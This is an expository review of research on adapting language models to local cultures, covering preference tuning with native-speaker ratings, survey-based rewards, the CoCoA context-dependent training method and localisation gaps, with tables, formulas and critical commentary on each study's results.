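In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. Their dataset has 3,490 culturally specific questions, 2,245 about Chinese, Arab or Japanese culture and the rest about other places. The questions cover cultural items, opinions about them, social norms, everyday common sense, and language, including proverbs and slang.

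Most of the questions came from existing datasets, which had few about norms and daily life, so native speakers who had lived abroad searched social media for posts about culture shock and wrote roughly 650 more. One was whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers start.

Nine models answered every question: GPT-4o, plus a large and a small version each of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. Native speakers ranked the answers by how culturally appropriate they were and rated them from 1 to 10. This produced 31,700 rated responses, including some written by people. The highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question became a training pair.

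Guo and colleagues then trained four small models with DPO, separately for each language, and tested them on 150 new questions per culture. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with a human-written reference. Its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with native speakers' scores.

| Model | Chinese, before → after | Arabic, before → after | Japanese, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
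| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every average rose, though some changes are too small to mean much with 150 questions. The largest gain was 29%, for Llama in Chinese. The tuned models also did better on most questions from two other cultural benchmarks, and Llama's scores on general tests hardly changed.

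Guo and colleagues conclude that preference tuning works best on models that already have some knowledge of the culture. Mistral's results are consistent with this: it started with low scores and barely improved, and its score on questions about Chinese items fell from 3.03 to 2.43. But Llama also started well behind Gemma and Qwen, and it gained more than either of them in all three languages, so a low starting score alone doesn't predict failure. Llama may have had more cultural knowledge than its first answers suggested, while Mistral did not, but we can't tell from the scores.

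Results from Japanese models better support the idea that knowledge has to come first. Developers made the Swallow models by further pretraining Llama, Gemma and Mistral on Japanese text and then instruction-tuning them in Japanese. The Swallow version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.69 on the Japanese questions, against 2.63 for the original. Preference tuning raised the Swallow version to 6.01, above the 5.82 scored by the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, but it raised the original Llama 3.1 8B only to 3.11.

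Preference tuning also usually beat a simple prompt telling the untuned model to answer as a native of the relevant culture. The tuned models scored higher in nine of the twelve combinations of model and language. Qwen in Chinese was an exception, scoring 7.94 with the prompt and 7.61 with tuning. If a model is already strong in a language, the prompt is probably worth trying first.

### Whether the judges need to be local

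Any preference data might improve a model's answers, so Guo and colleagues also trained the four models on general preference datasets. Most of these were machine translations from English, with GPT-4 either ranking the answers or supplying the ones assumed to be better. Training on the native speakers' ratings produced higher scores than training on every general dataset in ten of the twelve combinations, and fell less than 0.1 points behind in the other two. The native speakers' ratings covered 644 questions in Arabic and 757 in Japanese, while the largest general datasets had about 2,100 and 12,900 pairs. In Chinese, the datasets were closer in size.

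This comparison changes both the questions and the judges. A method called MAPO helps separate their effects. It used the same cultural questions, but the model generated its own answers and a translation model helped rank them, without native speakers. Native speakers' ratings did better in nine of the twelve combinations. For Llama in Chinese, MAPO reached 4.75, close to the 4.89 from human ratings and well above the 4.16 from the best general dataset, so most of the gain over that dataset came from training on questions about Chinese culture. But for Gemma in Chinese, MAPO lowered the score from 6.49 to 6.34, while human ratings raised it to 6.90. Native speakers' judgments therefore add some benefit, but the amount depends on the model.

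Training on ratings also worked better than training on human-written answers. When Guo and colleagues trained the models to reproduce those answers instead, Gemma's Japanese score fell from 5.09 to 3.49 and Qwen's Chinese score fell from 7.29 to 5.40.

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, got much larger changes without asking local people to choose between answers. They wanted to stop small models from insulting or stereotyping cultures. They wrote hostile test questions for 11 cultures, each identified by its language. Some questions were the same for every culture, such as what kind of person would give up their independence to become a housewife. Others concerned a stereotype about one culture, such as the supposed xenophobia of Arabs.

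Their preference dataset has 1,138 general harmful questions, 17,439 culture-specific harmful questions and about 6,700 harmless ones. For some of the harmful questions, the preferred answer came from one of two Llama models, chosen at random and told to answer safely, and the rejected answer came from a Mistral model told to answer harmfully. For others, GPT-4 chose between two safe answers. Students did check whether the test questions were culturally harmful, with seven annotators for each culture.

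Banerjee and colleagues tried DPO and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). ORPO, which needs no reference model, trains a model to reproduce the preferred answer and adds a penalty when the rejected answer is too likely by comparison. The table shows the share of harmful answers, averaged over the 11 cultures. GPT-4 and the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled the answers, and human experts decided the cases on which the two disagreed.

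| Model | Questions | Before | After DPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4B | General | 9.3% | 32.6% | 3.1% |
| Phi 4B | Culture-specific | 35.6% | 56.4% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B | General | 17.7% | 14.7% | 3.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Culture-specific | 72.0% | 38.7% | 2.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | General | 36.1% | 11.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | Culture-specific | 35.0% | 14.1% | 2.2% |

ORPO nearly eliminated harmful answers. DPO helped Mistral and Llama but made Phi much worse, although it reduced harmful answers from all three models in longer conversations. The second log-ratio in the DPO loss makes unsafe answers less likely, so Banerjee and colleagues' explanation for the difference, that DPO has no mechanism for doing this, can't be right as stated. A more likely reason is that ORPO also trains the model directly on the safe answer, while DPO only compares the safe answer with the unsafe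 one.

The paper's headline result for Mistral, a fall from 71.96% to 3.07%, compares the figure for culture-specific questions before tuning with the figure for general questions after tuning. When each set of questions is compared with itself, the figure falls from 72.0% to 2.4% for culture-specific questions and from 17.7% to 3.1% for general ones, so Mistral improved on both.

These results show that preference tuning can change how a model talks about cultures, but not that local judges are necessary or that local people would like the new answers. For example, a refusal counts as harmless even if it doesn't help the person asking, but Banerjee and colleagues checked for excessive refusals on a separate test and found almost no change.

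### Learning what is distinctive about a country

People in different countries often prefer the same answers. A Mexican and a Canadian will both prefer a clear answer to a confused one, so training a model on such pairs of answers teaches it nothing specific to Mexico. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) therefore attempts to select the pairs that do reflect a particular country's preferences.

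They adapt an existing "global" reward model, trained on broad preference data, to one country at a time. A reward model scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. Their training data comes from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries rated language models' answers, often on controversial topics. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom as majority cultures and used Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

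The method first discards pairs on which the global model already agrees with the local person. It then gives each remaining pair a weight *W*, based on the global model's scores *r*_glo for the answer that the local person preferred and the one they rejected:

$$W = \min\left(e^{\left(r_{\text{glo}}(y_+) - r_{\text{glo}}(y_-)\right)/T},\ 1\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L} = -W \log \sigma\left(r(y_+) - r(y_-)\right)$$

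The second formula is the usual loss for a reward model *r*, multiplied by the weight. It has the same form as the DPO loss, with scores in place of log-ratios. The constant *T* controls how quickly the weight falls as the disagreement grows. With *T* at 1, the weight is about 0.61 if the global model scores the local person's choice 0.5 points below the other answer, and about 0.05 if the gap is 3 points.

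Oh and colleagues reason that a small disagreement probably reflects a subtle cultural difference, while a large one is more likely to be an error or an extreme view. This may often be true, but the method then limits how far a culture's preferences can differ from the global model's. If Mexicans consistently preferred an answer that the global model scored very low, the method would treat the most distinctive preference in the data as noise.

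Accuracy here is how often a reward model agreed with local people's choices between two answers. For a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, average accuracy was 58.6% before any training, 62.1% after ordinary training on all of a country's pairs, and 63.4% with the best settings of the new method. The reported gain of up to 7 points is for Mexico, where an earlier setting raised accuracy from 60.9% to 67.7%. The best settings overall gave Mexico only 63.4%.

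With the larger Tülu 3 reward model, weighting without filtering scored 63.0% on average and ordinary training scored 62.9%. Adding the filter made the results worse than those of ordinary training. The method's main benefit may therefore be that it needs less data, since it keeps only about a third to a half of the pairs.

To check whether a reward model had become too one-sided, Oh and colleagues also used "true country-specific" pairs, on which local people and the global model disagree. When they filtered the data without weighting it, accuracy on these pairs rose to 63%, but accuracy on all pairs fell to 47%, which is below chance. They warn that they defined the pairs this way for ease of measurement, and that disagreement with one reward model does not establish an authentic cultural value, which would take ethnographic research.

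The samples were also small. A country needed just over 20 participants to be included, and about 15% of each country's participants went into the test set, which is three or four people for a country near the minimum. All the conversations were in English, so they may not reflect what people in Chile, Mexico or Israel would prefer in Spanish or Hebrew.

### Replacing annotators with survey answers

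The World Values Survey already contains the views of many thousands of people, so several groups have tried to train on it instead of hiring judges. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CultureRL*, turn survey answers into written norms and reward a model for following them:

1. They select 62 survey questions on which countries differ and which concern core values, such as gender roles or family duties.
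2. For each country, they turn the most common answer into a sentence. One of the Turkish norms is that work should always come first, even if it means less spare time.
3. They sort the questions into eight groups by topic.
4. During training, the model writes several answers to a new question, and the software finds the group of norms closest to that question.
5. GPT-4o-mini compares each answer with the country's norms. An answer gets +1 if it supports at least one norm, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is unrelated or evasive.

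The training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each answer's reward *r*ᵢ with the others for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four answers receive +1, +1, 0 and −1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.83. The first two answers each get an advantage of 0.90 and become more likely, while the others get −0.30 and −1.51 and become less likely. The evasive answer, which received 0, gets a negative advantage because the two better answers raised the mean above 0.

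Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B for nine countries, including Bangladesh and Iraq. Training a single model for all nine raised its average similarity to the World Values Survey from 72.5 to 82.8 out of 100. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers reached 79.5. Some improvement was to be expected, since the norms used in training come from the same survey. The result on Hofstede's questionnaire is more informative. The average distance from the countries' scores fell from 246 to 118, compared with 135 for ordinary fine-tuning.

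GPT-4o-mini gave the correct reward on 81% of the 101 examples that Zhao and colleagues labelled by hand. All of these examples used Chinese norms, so its accuracy on norms from Bangladesh or Iraq is unknown.

Xu, Leng and colleagues go further and use hardly any outside data. Their method, CultureSPA, has a model produce its own training examples. Starting from 260 questions in the World Values Survey, Llama 3 8B wrote about 13,000 more questions. It answered each once with no culture named and once as a person from each of 18 countries. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the 62,127 answers that changed when the prompt named a country.

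One tuning method assumes that an answer that stays the same across countries probably reflects the model's default, while one that changes reflects something the model has learned about the country. In a comparison that supports this assumption, training on the unchanged answers made the model less like survey respondents in Asia and Africa, and training on the changed ones worked best overall.

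The improvement was small, however. The average alignment score rose from 66.2 to 67.3 out of 100 with an ordinary cultural prompt, and the tuned model reached 69.1 with more elaborate prompts. The method cannot correct a model's error about a country, because the model would train on that error. Xu and colleagues also name the country in the prompt during both training and testing. The tuned model responds somewhat better to cultural prompting, but its default answers may be no different.

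Czolgowski and Iyasele looked at what happens to everyone else when a model is tuned for particular groups. They described 63 kinds of people from China, Slovakia and the United States by sex, age and education, and had each model answer the question about God 100 times for each description. They then measured the distance between the model's answers and those of the corresponding people in the survey:

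$$\hat{W}_1 = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left|F_P(k) - F_Q(k)\right|$$

*F*_P(*k*) is the share of people who chose *k* or lower, and *F*_Q(*k*) is the same share for the model. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If half the group chose 1 and half chose 10, a model that always answered 5 would have a distance of 0.5.

One of the models was Bielik 11B, from Poland. Its five worst matches were all groups of Americans, so Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned it on those groups' most common answers to 236 other survey questions, none of them about religion. The training used LoRA and took less than 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. Afterwards, the model's answers to the question about God were closer to all five groups' answers, and the average distance was 16.8% smaller.

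But after fine-tuning, Bielik's five worst matches were all groups of older Chinese people, although it had previously matched Chinese respondents better than Slovaks or Americans. Fine-tuning had moved the error from one country to another, and someone who checked only the five American groups would have missed it. This result comes from a single test question, and the training copied survey answers instead of comparing preferred and rejected ones. Even so, anyone who tunes a model for one group should test it on others.

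### Who speaks for a culture, and at what cost

Nine people supplied most of the judgments in Guo and colleagues' dataset: two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese. Another nine rated samples of the answers as a check, and the two sets of ratings agreed closely. But the researchers had deliberately left out very controversial questions, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified. People from the same country can agree about how to address an elderly neighbour and still disagree about religion or divorce, so the high agreement does not mean that two people can represent a country on such divisive subjects.

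The Chinese and Arab annotators were university students, and the Japanese annotators were graduates who had spent time abroad. Such people are good at noticing customs that others take for granted, but they may not share the views of older people in villages. Just two annotators represented the whole Arab world, and tuning a model for one Arab country does not necessarily improve it for another.

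Native speakers don't know everything about their culture. Guo and colleagues asked annotators whether they knew the answers to the questions without looking them up. The Chinese annotators knew 96% of the answers about social norms. The Japanese annotators knew only 17% of the answers about cultural items, and the Arab annotators only 20% of those about language and literature. A native speaker is a good judge of manners, but a reference book or a specialist would be better for a question about classical poetry.

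Surveys include a much wider range of people, but training on only the most common answer discards most of that range. When asked how important God is in their lives, Americans choose 10 more often than any other number, but only 39% choose it. Treating 10 as the American norm would misrepresent the majority and could also make a model's answers less varied.

Guo and colleagues paid annotators $18 an hour. If rating an answer took one minute, 31,700 ratings would cost about $9,500 for the three languages, not counting the time spent finding and writing questions. At the same rate, 50 cultures would cost roughly $160,000. A large AI company could easily afford that, but a university group in Assam probably could not. A smaller dataset can also help. In Guo and colleagues' tests, using a quarter of the Chinese pairs improved the models, though using all of them worked better.

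Finding suitable questions may be harder than paying the judges. Guo and colleagues found that only 457 of the 14,210 Arabic examples in Aya, a large multilingual dataset written by people, concerned culture. Arabic has hundreds of millions of speakers, so a low-resource culture would have far fewer examples. Its models would probably also contain less information about it, which may matter because preference tuning did little for Mistral, the weakest model in the Chinese and Arabic tests. The people with the most reason to want different answers may therefore need to supply texts about their culture before their judgments make much difference.

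## The case for making preferences depend on context

A model that always ranks local answers higher has only replaced one bias with another. Lee and colleagues therefore want a model to favour sikhye over espresso when a sentence requires a Korean drink, but to favour neither when nothing in the sentence points to Korea. Their method, CoCoA, trains both behaviours at once.

### Why equal treatment can be the wrong target

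Most methods for reducing social bias aim for equal treatment in every context. In *BiasEdit*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to make a model assign equal probability to "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and the same sentence with "determined" in place of "soft". They train small networks that adjust some of the model's weights until the two probabilities are similar. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model to forget stereotyped sentences and retain their opposites. Their method, BiasUnlearn, swaps the two sets if the bias reverses. On StereoSet, a test where 50% means no preference, it cut Llama 3 8B's preference for stereotyped sentences from 67.7% to 51.7%.

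This is a reasonable goal for stereotypes about girls, but it would also erase the preference for sikhye when the request is for a Korean drink. Lee and colleagues call this loss cultural homogenisation.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) see the same problem across fairness research. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, they reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 give higher scores to models that ignore differences between groups. One example they give of the consequences is that Google's Gemini recommended the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China.

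Wang and colleagues then wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for a distinction between groups. One is about who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, a Lakota or a white American. Telling models to be unbiased made them worse at these questions in nearly every test. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences helped, but the models also began to draw distinctions without reason. The researchers doubt that any single prompt can get a model to recognize when a difference matters.

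*Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) examines how bias mitigation affects models' cultural knowledge. Its dataset, SOBACO, has 11,952 multiple-choice questions in Japanese, arranged in pairs. In one pair, Sato and Suzuki went to the same high school, and the model has to say which of them has the higher position. In the social-bias version, Suzuki went on to a prestigious university and Sato did not, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. In the cultural version, Suzuki bows deeply when Sato enters the meeting room, which in Japan suggests that Sato is senior.

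Yamamoto and colleagues gave the questions to ten models, with an ordinary prompt and with four prompts meant to reduce bias. The more a prompt reduced a model's social bias, the more cultural accuracy the model tended to lose. The rank correlation between the two changes was 0.61, compared with 0.03 between the change in bias and the change in accuracy on general-knowledge questions. In the worst case, cultural accuracy fell by 75%.

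The instruction-tuned Swallow 70B was prompted to answer and then answer again without stereotypes. This lowered the average probability the model gave to the stereotyped answer from 0.40 to 0.13, but it also lowered the probability of the correct cultural answer from 0.50 to 0.27. Fine-tuning the same model on a different bias benchmark also reduced both its social bias and its cultural accuracy.

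The main reason seems to be that the models switched to answering "unknown". With the same two-step prompt, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B chose "unknown" for 84% of the cultural questions, up from 25%, although that is the right answer to only about 2% of them. The general-knowledge questions have no "unknown" option, so they could not reveal this kind of error, which probably makes the contrast between 0.61 and 0.03 too strong.

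The dataset is also narrower than its size suggests, since all the questions come from 66 pairs of templates. None of the prompts told the models to avoid stereotypes while still using what they know about Japan. The two aims don't always conflict, since with the ordinary prompt, a DeepSeek reasoning model had the highest accuracy on cultural questions (67%) and showed less social bias than the other four models of its size. The results are a good argument against simply telling models to be unbiased, but they do not show that a model needs special training to tell the two kinds of question apart.

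### How CoCoA works

Each training example consists of a local item, a Western item of the same type and two sentences. For Korean, the items could be sikhye and espresso, with "A representative Korean dessert drink ___" as the grounded sentence and "Alone at home, drinking ___" as the neutral one. The model scores both items in both sentences, so making sikhye more likely everywhere would help with the first sentence and hurt with the second.

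The score of an item *e* in a context *c* is its log-probability minus some or all of its baseline:

$$s(e \mid c) = \ell(e \mid c) - \alpha\,\ell_0(e)$$

Here ℓ(*e* | *c*) is the item's log-probability in the sentence, and ℓ₀(*e*) is the log-probability the original model gives the item without a sentence. The constant α controls how much of this baseline to subtract.

As an invented example, suppose espresso has a log-probability of −3 in the Korean sentence and −5 with no context, while sikhye has −6 and −12. With α at 1, espresso scores −3 + 5 = 2 and sikhye scores −6 + 12 = 6. Espresso is still more probable in the sentence, but sikhye scores higher because the sentence raised its probability more.

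Lee and colleagues set α to 1 for grounded sentences and to 0.3 for neutral ones during training. They use the lower value because neutral sentences contain little cultural information, so each item stays close to its baseline. Subtracting the whole baseline would leave hardly any difference for the training to correct. In testing, they set α to 1 for both.

For the grounded sentence *c*_g, training reduces this loss, where *e*_l is the local item and *e*_o is the one from the other culture:

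$$\mathcal{L}_g = -\log \sigma\left(s(e_l \mid c_g) - s(e_o \mid c_g)\right)$$

This has the same form as the loss in DPO. It is 0.69 when the items tie, about 0.02 when the local item is 4 points ahead, and about 4.02 when it is 4 points behind.

For the neutral sentence, let Δ be the local item's score minus the Western item's score, and let Δ₀ be the same gap in the original model. Two more losses apply:

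$$\mathcal{L}_n = \left(\frac{\Delta}{10}\right)^2 \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_d = \left(\frac{\Delta - \Delta_0}{10}\right)^2$$

The neutral loss (left) penalises any gap between the items, while the drift penalty (right) applies to any change from the original model's gap. Lee and colleagues added the drift penalty because the grounded loss changes weights that the model also uses for neutral sentences, and the neutral loss alone did not keep the model stable on those sentences.

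The neutral loss pulls the gap towards zero and the drift penalty pulls it back towards its old value, so together they aim for something in between. By default, the neutral loss has a weight of 2 and the drift penalty a weight of 1:

$$J(\Delta) = 2\left(\frac{\Delta}{10}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta - \Delta_0}{10}\right)^2$$

The minimum is where the derivative is zero:

$$4\Delta + 2(\Delta - \Delta_0) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = \frac{\Delta_0}{3}$$

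The target is therefore a third of the original gap. If sikhye starts 6 points ahead of espresso in a neutral sentence, the target is a gap of 2 points. The combined loss is 0.24 at that gap, compared with 0.36 at a gap of zero and 0.72 at the original gap. Training may not reach this target, because the grounded loss acts on the same weights.

Lee and colleagues trained a separate LoRA adapter, a small addition to a model's weights, for each model and language. They included a step that removes part of the conflict when the grounded and neutral losses push the weights in opposing directions, but adding the two updates without this step worked equally well.

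### Results on four models and ten language settings

The tests use contexts and items in Arabic from CAMeL and in nine Asian languages from Camellia. None of the test sentences or items appeared in training. The overall average CBS in grounded contexts, which should be close to 0, fell from 43 to 24. In neutral contexts, where the target is 50, it rose from about 46 to 50.2.

The table gives the grounded score first and the neutral score second, each averaged over the ten language settings. It includes BiasEdit and BiasUnlearn, which Lee and colleagues adapted by replacing their pairs of stereotyped and opposite sentences with pairs of local and Western items.

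| Model | Original | BiasUnlearn | BiasEdit | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.4 / 43.4 | 39.1 / 47.2 | 36.9 / 36.7 | 15.2 / 50.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.7 / 45.8 | 42.3 / 46.6 | 35.5 / 35.4 | 24.9 / 50.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.4 / 47.5 | 47.3 / 47.3 | 46.5 / 46.7 | 35.5 / 47.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.6 / 48.6 | 46.7 / 48.7 | 39.9 / 39.4 | 20.6 / 52.2 |

Only CoCoA produced a clear difference between the two kinds of context. BiasUnlearn changed little. BiasEdit lowered both scores for Qwen and Mistral, so it favoured local items whether or not the sentence required them. With Llama in Korean, it cut the grounded score from 47.0 to 20.8 and the neutral score from 49.4 to 21.8.

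The comparison puts BiasEdit and BiasUnlearn at a disadvantage in two ways. Lee and colleagues trained them only on neutral sentences, so neither could learn how to handle a sentence that mentions Korea. Both were also trained on ordinary probabilities, because their losses don't allow for subtracting a baseline, but the test does subtract one. A model could therefore give two drinks the same probability, which is BiasEdit's goal, and still get an unbalanced score.

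Removing parts of CoCoA is a better test of the argument, since everything else about the training stays the same. These are the results for Llama, averaged over the ten settings, with the default weights for the remaining parts:

| Training | Grounded (target 0) | Neutral (target 50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 43.4 |
| All three losses | 15 | 53 |
| No grounded loss | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| No neutral loss | 13.4 | 37.0 |
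| No drift penalty | 15.2 | 58.8 |

Without the grounded loss, CoCoA trains only for balance, and the model then prefers Western items in more than half of the comparisons, even in sentences about the local culture. This is the strongest evidence that aiming for neutrality everywhere makes a model worse at cultural questions. Without the neutral loss, the model also prefers local items in neutral sentences. The drift penalty has almost no effect on grounded sentences but keeps the neutral score closer to 50.

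The results varied widely between languages, which the averages don't show. Llama's grounded score in Korean fell from 47.0 to 3.6, about the best result that could be expected from the method. Mistral's grounded score in Malayalam fell only from 56.1 to 44.6, and its neutral score was 44.4, so after training it still did not distinguish between the two kinds of sentence. Llama's grounded score fell by an average of 32 points in Korean, Japanese and Chinese but by only 17 in the five South Asian languages, although the two groups started at nearly the same level. Lee and colleagues say that the original level of bias does not explain this difference.

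The adapters lowered Llama's scores by only 0.02 to 0.38 points on five standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, and hardly changed its scores on two tests of social stereotypes. But these tests are in English, and all the adapters learned from text in other languages. A Korean adapter could make a model's Korean worse without affecting its English scores.

With a separate adapter for each language, a developer also has to know which one to load, so Lee and colleagues trained a single Llama adapter on all ten settings. It lowered the grounded score from 36.4 to 17.2, about 91% of the improvement from separate adapters. But the neutral score rose to 56.2, a lean towards Western items about as large as the original lean towards local ones. Separate adapters averaged 53.5 with the same default weights and 50.3 with tuned weights, so roughly half of the gap between 56.2 and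 50.3 comes from using one set of weights for every language. Interference between the languages may account for the rest.

### Could a prompt do the same?

Lee and colleagues also tried two prompts from CultureSPA. One begins "You are a person with Korean cultural background", with the culture changed to match the language. The other adds an instruction to think about how that culture differs from Western ones.

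| Model | Prompt | Grounded | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 36.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Persona | 36.2 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Persona and comparison | 36.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 41.7 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | Persona | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Persona and comparison | 41.7 | 43.4 |

The grounded scores stayed almost the same, and the neutral scores moved further from 50. This is surprising because naming a country often changed a model's answers a great deal in the survey experiments. One explanation is that the grounded sentences already mention the culture, so the persona adds little new information, whereas in a neutral sentence the persona is the only cue.

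The test also put prompting at a disadvantage. This version of Llama has had no instruction tuning, so it is unlikely to treat the persona as an instruction. Qwen has had instruction tuning, but the test scores the drink straight after the sentence, so the model can't do the thinking that the second prompt asks for. These results show that two simple personas don't work in a fill-in-the-blank test, but they are much weaker evidence about what a chatbot could do with better instructions and time to reason.

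Some evidence suggests that a more careful prompt could help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models can often recognise relevant differences between groups but default to equal treatment because it is easier. Their remedy has the model first decide whether group membership should matter in the situation, then use that decision to answer the question.

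Zhang and colleagues tested this method on ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, using the four of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks that concern values. It scored highest of five methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The score counts only questions where drawing a distinction is correct, so a prompt that led models to draw distinctions everywhere would also score well. Zhang and colleagues found that correcting a model's first decision did not always improve its final answer.

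They did not test the method on names or drinks. It would still be the obvious alternative to CoCoA, because it needs no training and works on closed models. Unlike a fixed persona, it also makes the model decide whether context matters before answering.

### Has the model learned to match the culture?

CoCoA's grounded scores improved almost entirely because Western items became less likely. On average, Llama's log-probability for a Western item in a grounded sentence fell by 6.87, which makes the item about a thousandth as likely as before. The log-probability of local items rose by only 0.21 on average, and it rose for barely more than half of them.

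Lee and colleagues see this as a good sign. They think the model has learned only that espresso is a poor answer to a request for a Korean drink, not that Koreans always drink sikhye. They also point out that Western items became slightly more likely in neutral sentences, so the model hasn't learned to avoid them in general.

That rules out the simplest shortcut, but a model could still do well by learning to avoid Western items whenever a sentence mentions a culture. Every item from another culture in the training data is Western, which in Camellia means North American or European, and every grounded sentence in Korean points to Korea. This shortcut would not favor sikhye over Japanese sake in a sentence about Korea, and it might lead the model to avoid espresso in a Korean sentence about a café in Rome. Test sentences of both kinds would be easy to write and would show whether the model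 matches items to cultures or only ranks Western ones lower. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown what happens with several non-Western cultures at once.

The test also does not show what the model would write in place of espresso. It compares items from two lists, and a model that assigns espresso a thousandth of its earlier probability may prefer sikhye, "tea", or something on neither list. Lee and colleagues did not test open-ended writing, which is what most users see.

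The scoring method may also hide some of the bias. Lee and colleagues subtract each item's baseline to isolate the effect of the sentence, which makes sense for testing whether the model responds to context. But espresso's high baseline may be part of the bias, since it can come from training text that mentions Western things far more often. In the invented example above, sikhye scored 4 points higher than espresso, but the model would still have been about twenty times as likely to write "espresso".

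The large fall in the probability of Western items weakens this objection. The baseline is the same before and after training, so it cancels out of the comparison. The gap between local and Western items in grounded sentences therefore also widened by about 7 points in ordinary log-probabilities, which would be enough to reverse the order in the example. However, Lee and colleagues don't report the CBS without subtracting the baseline, so their score of 24 isn't comparable with the 30 to 40 that Naous and colleagues found on Camellia using ordinary probabilities.

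In neutral contexts, the original models leaned slightly towards local items on average, with a score of about 46, so moving the score to 50 made them a little more Western. The clearest case is Llama in Vietnamese, which originally favoured local items in about four comparisons in five (a score of 19.7). CoCoA raised its score to 36.0. By the benchmark's standard this is progress, but someone writing in Vietnamese might have preferred the original model. CoCoA relies on the assumption that an even split is the right default.

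An average near 50 can also come from errors that cancel out. After training, Mistral scored 58.6 in Korean and Gemma scored 38.7 in Japanese. In Llama's neutral sentences, only 54% of individual item pairs ended up closer to balance than before. The evidence that preferences respond to context is much stronger. Lee and colleagues found that 95.6% of the pairs in the test had moved further towards the local item in the grounded sentence than in the neutral one.

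Lee and colleagues also had to adjust some weights to get the neutral score near 50. They fixed the default weights in advance and kept them for 33 of the 40 combinations of model and language. They changed the weights for the other seven because the neutral score was too far from 50 on validation data, which was separate from the test data.

Some of the changes were large. With the default weights, for example, Llama's neutral score in Korean went from a nearly perfect 49.4 to 69.1. Raising the weight of the drift penalty from 1 to 20 brought it back to 51.3. At that setting, the combined target keeps ten elevenths of the original gap, so the training mostly preserves the model's neutral behaviour. This is sensible for a model that was already balanced, but anyone adding a new language would need enough labelled sentences to detect and correct such a shift.

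The benchmark probably differs most from ordinary use in its cues. CoCoA treats a cue as either present or absent, and native speakers sorted the sentences accordingly, but real requests often fall somewhere in between. For example, someone may ask in Korean what to serve when their parents-in-law visit, without mentioning Korea. Lee and colleagues say their results may not extend to such implicit or partial cues. A graded version of the method would need people to judge how strongly each sentence suggests a culture, and they would probably agree less often than they did about sentences that name one.

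## The case for steering a model's internal activations

Supporters of steering think models already store much of the local knowledge missing from their default answers. If so, a developer could bring it out by shifting a model's activations while it runs, without retraining the model or requiring users to name a culture.

*The Masked Advantage* (2026) gives this view some general support. It tests roughly 80 models on questions in English and in local languages across 13 locales, and separates a model's skill in a language from its access to local knowledge. In nearly all settings, models had better access to local knowledge in the local language, but their weak command of the language often hid this advantage.

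### Measuring the explicit–implicit localisation gap

The main experiment is by Veselovsky and colleagues, who put together nearly 12,000 test items about Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Each item offers two answers, usually a local one and an American one. Some ask which of two names the user probably has or which city they probably live in, and others concern food, customs and laws. The researchers varied the language of the question and whether it named the country:

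| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| English | "Around here, what is the most common alcoholic drink?" | "I live in Turkey", then the question |
| Turkish | The same question in Turkish | Both sentences in Turkish |

The explicit–implicit localisation gap compares the top right cell with the bottom left one:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{English, country named}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{local language, no country named})$$

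Across seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Gemma and Aya, the gap was usually above 10 percentage points. The largest was 68 points, for Aya 8B in Bengali. Bigger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 20 points for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 37 for the 8B version, and 22 for Gemma 2 27B, compared with 35 for the 9B version.

The formula changes the language and the context at the same time, so a model with poor Bengali would have a large gap even if it responded well to cultural cues. Refusals also make the results harder to interpret. When no country was named, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. Safety training is a likely reason, and it may also suppress some cultural knowledge, but it is sensible to decline to guess where a stranger lives.

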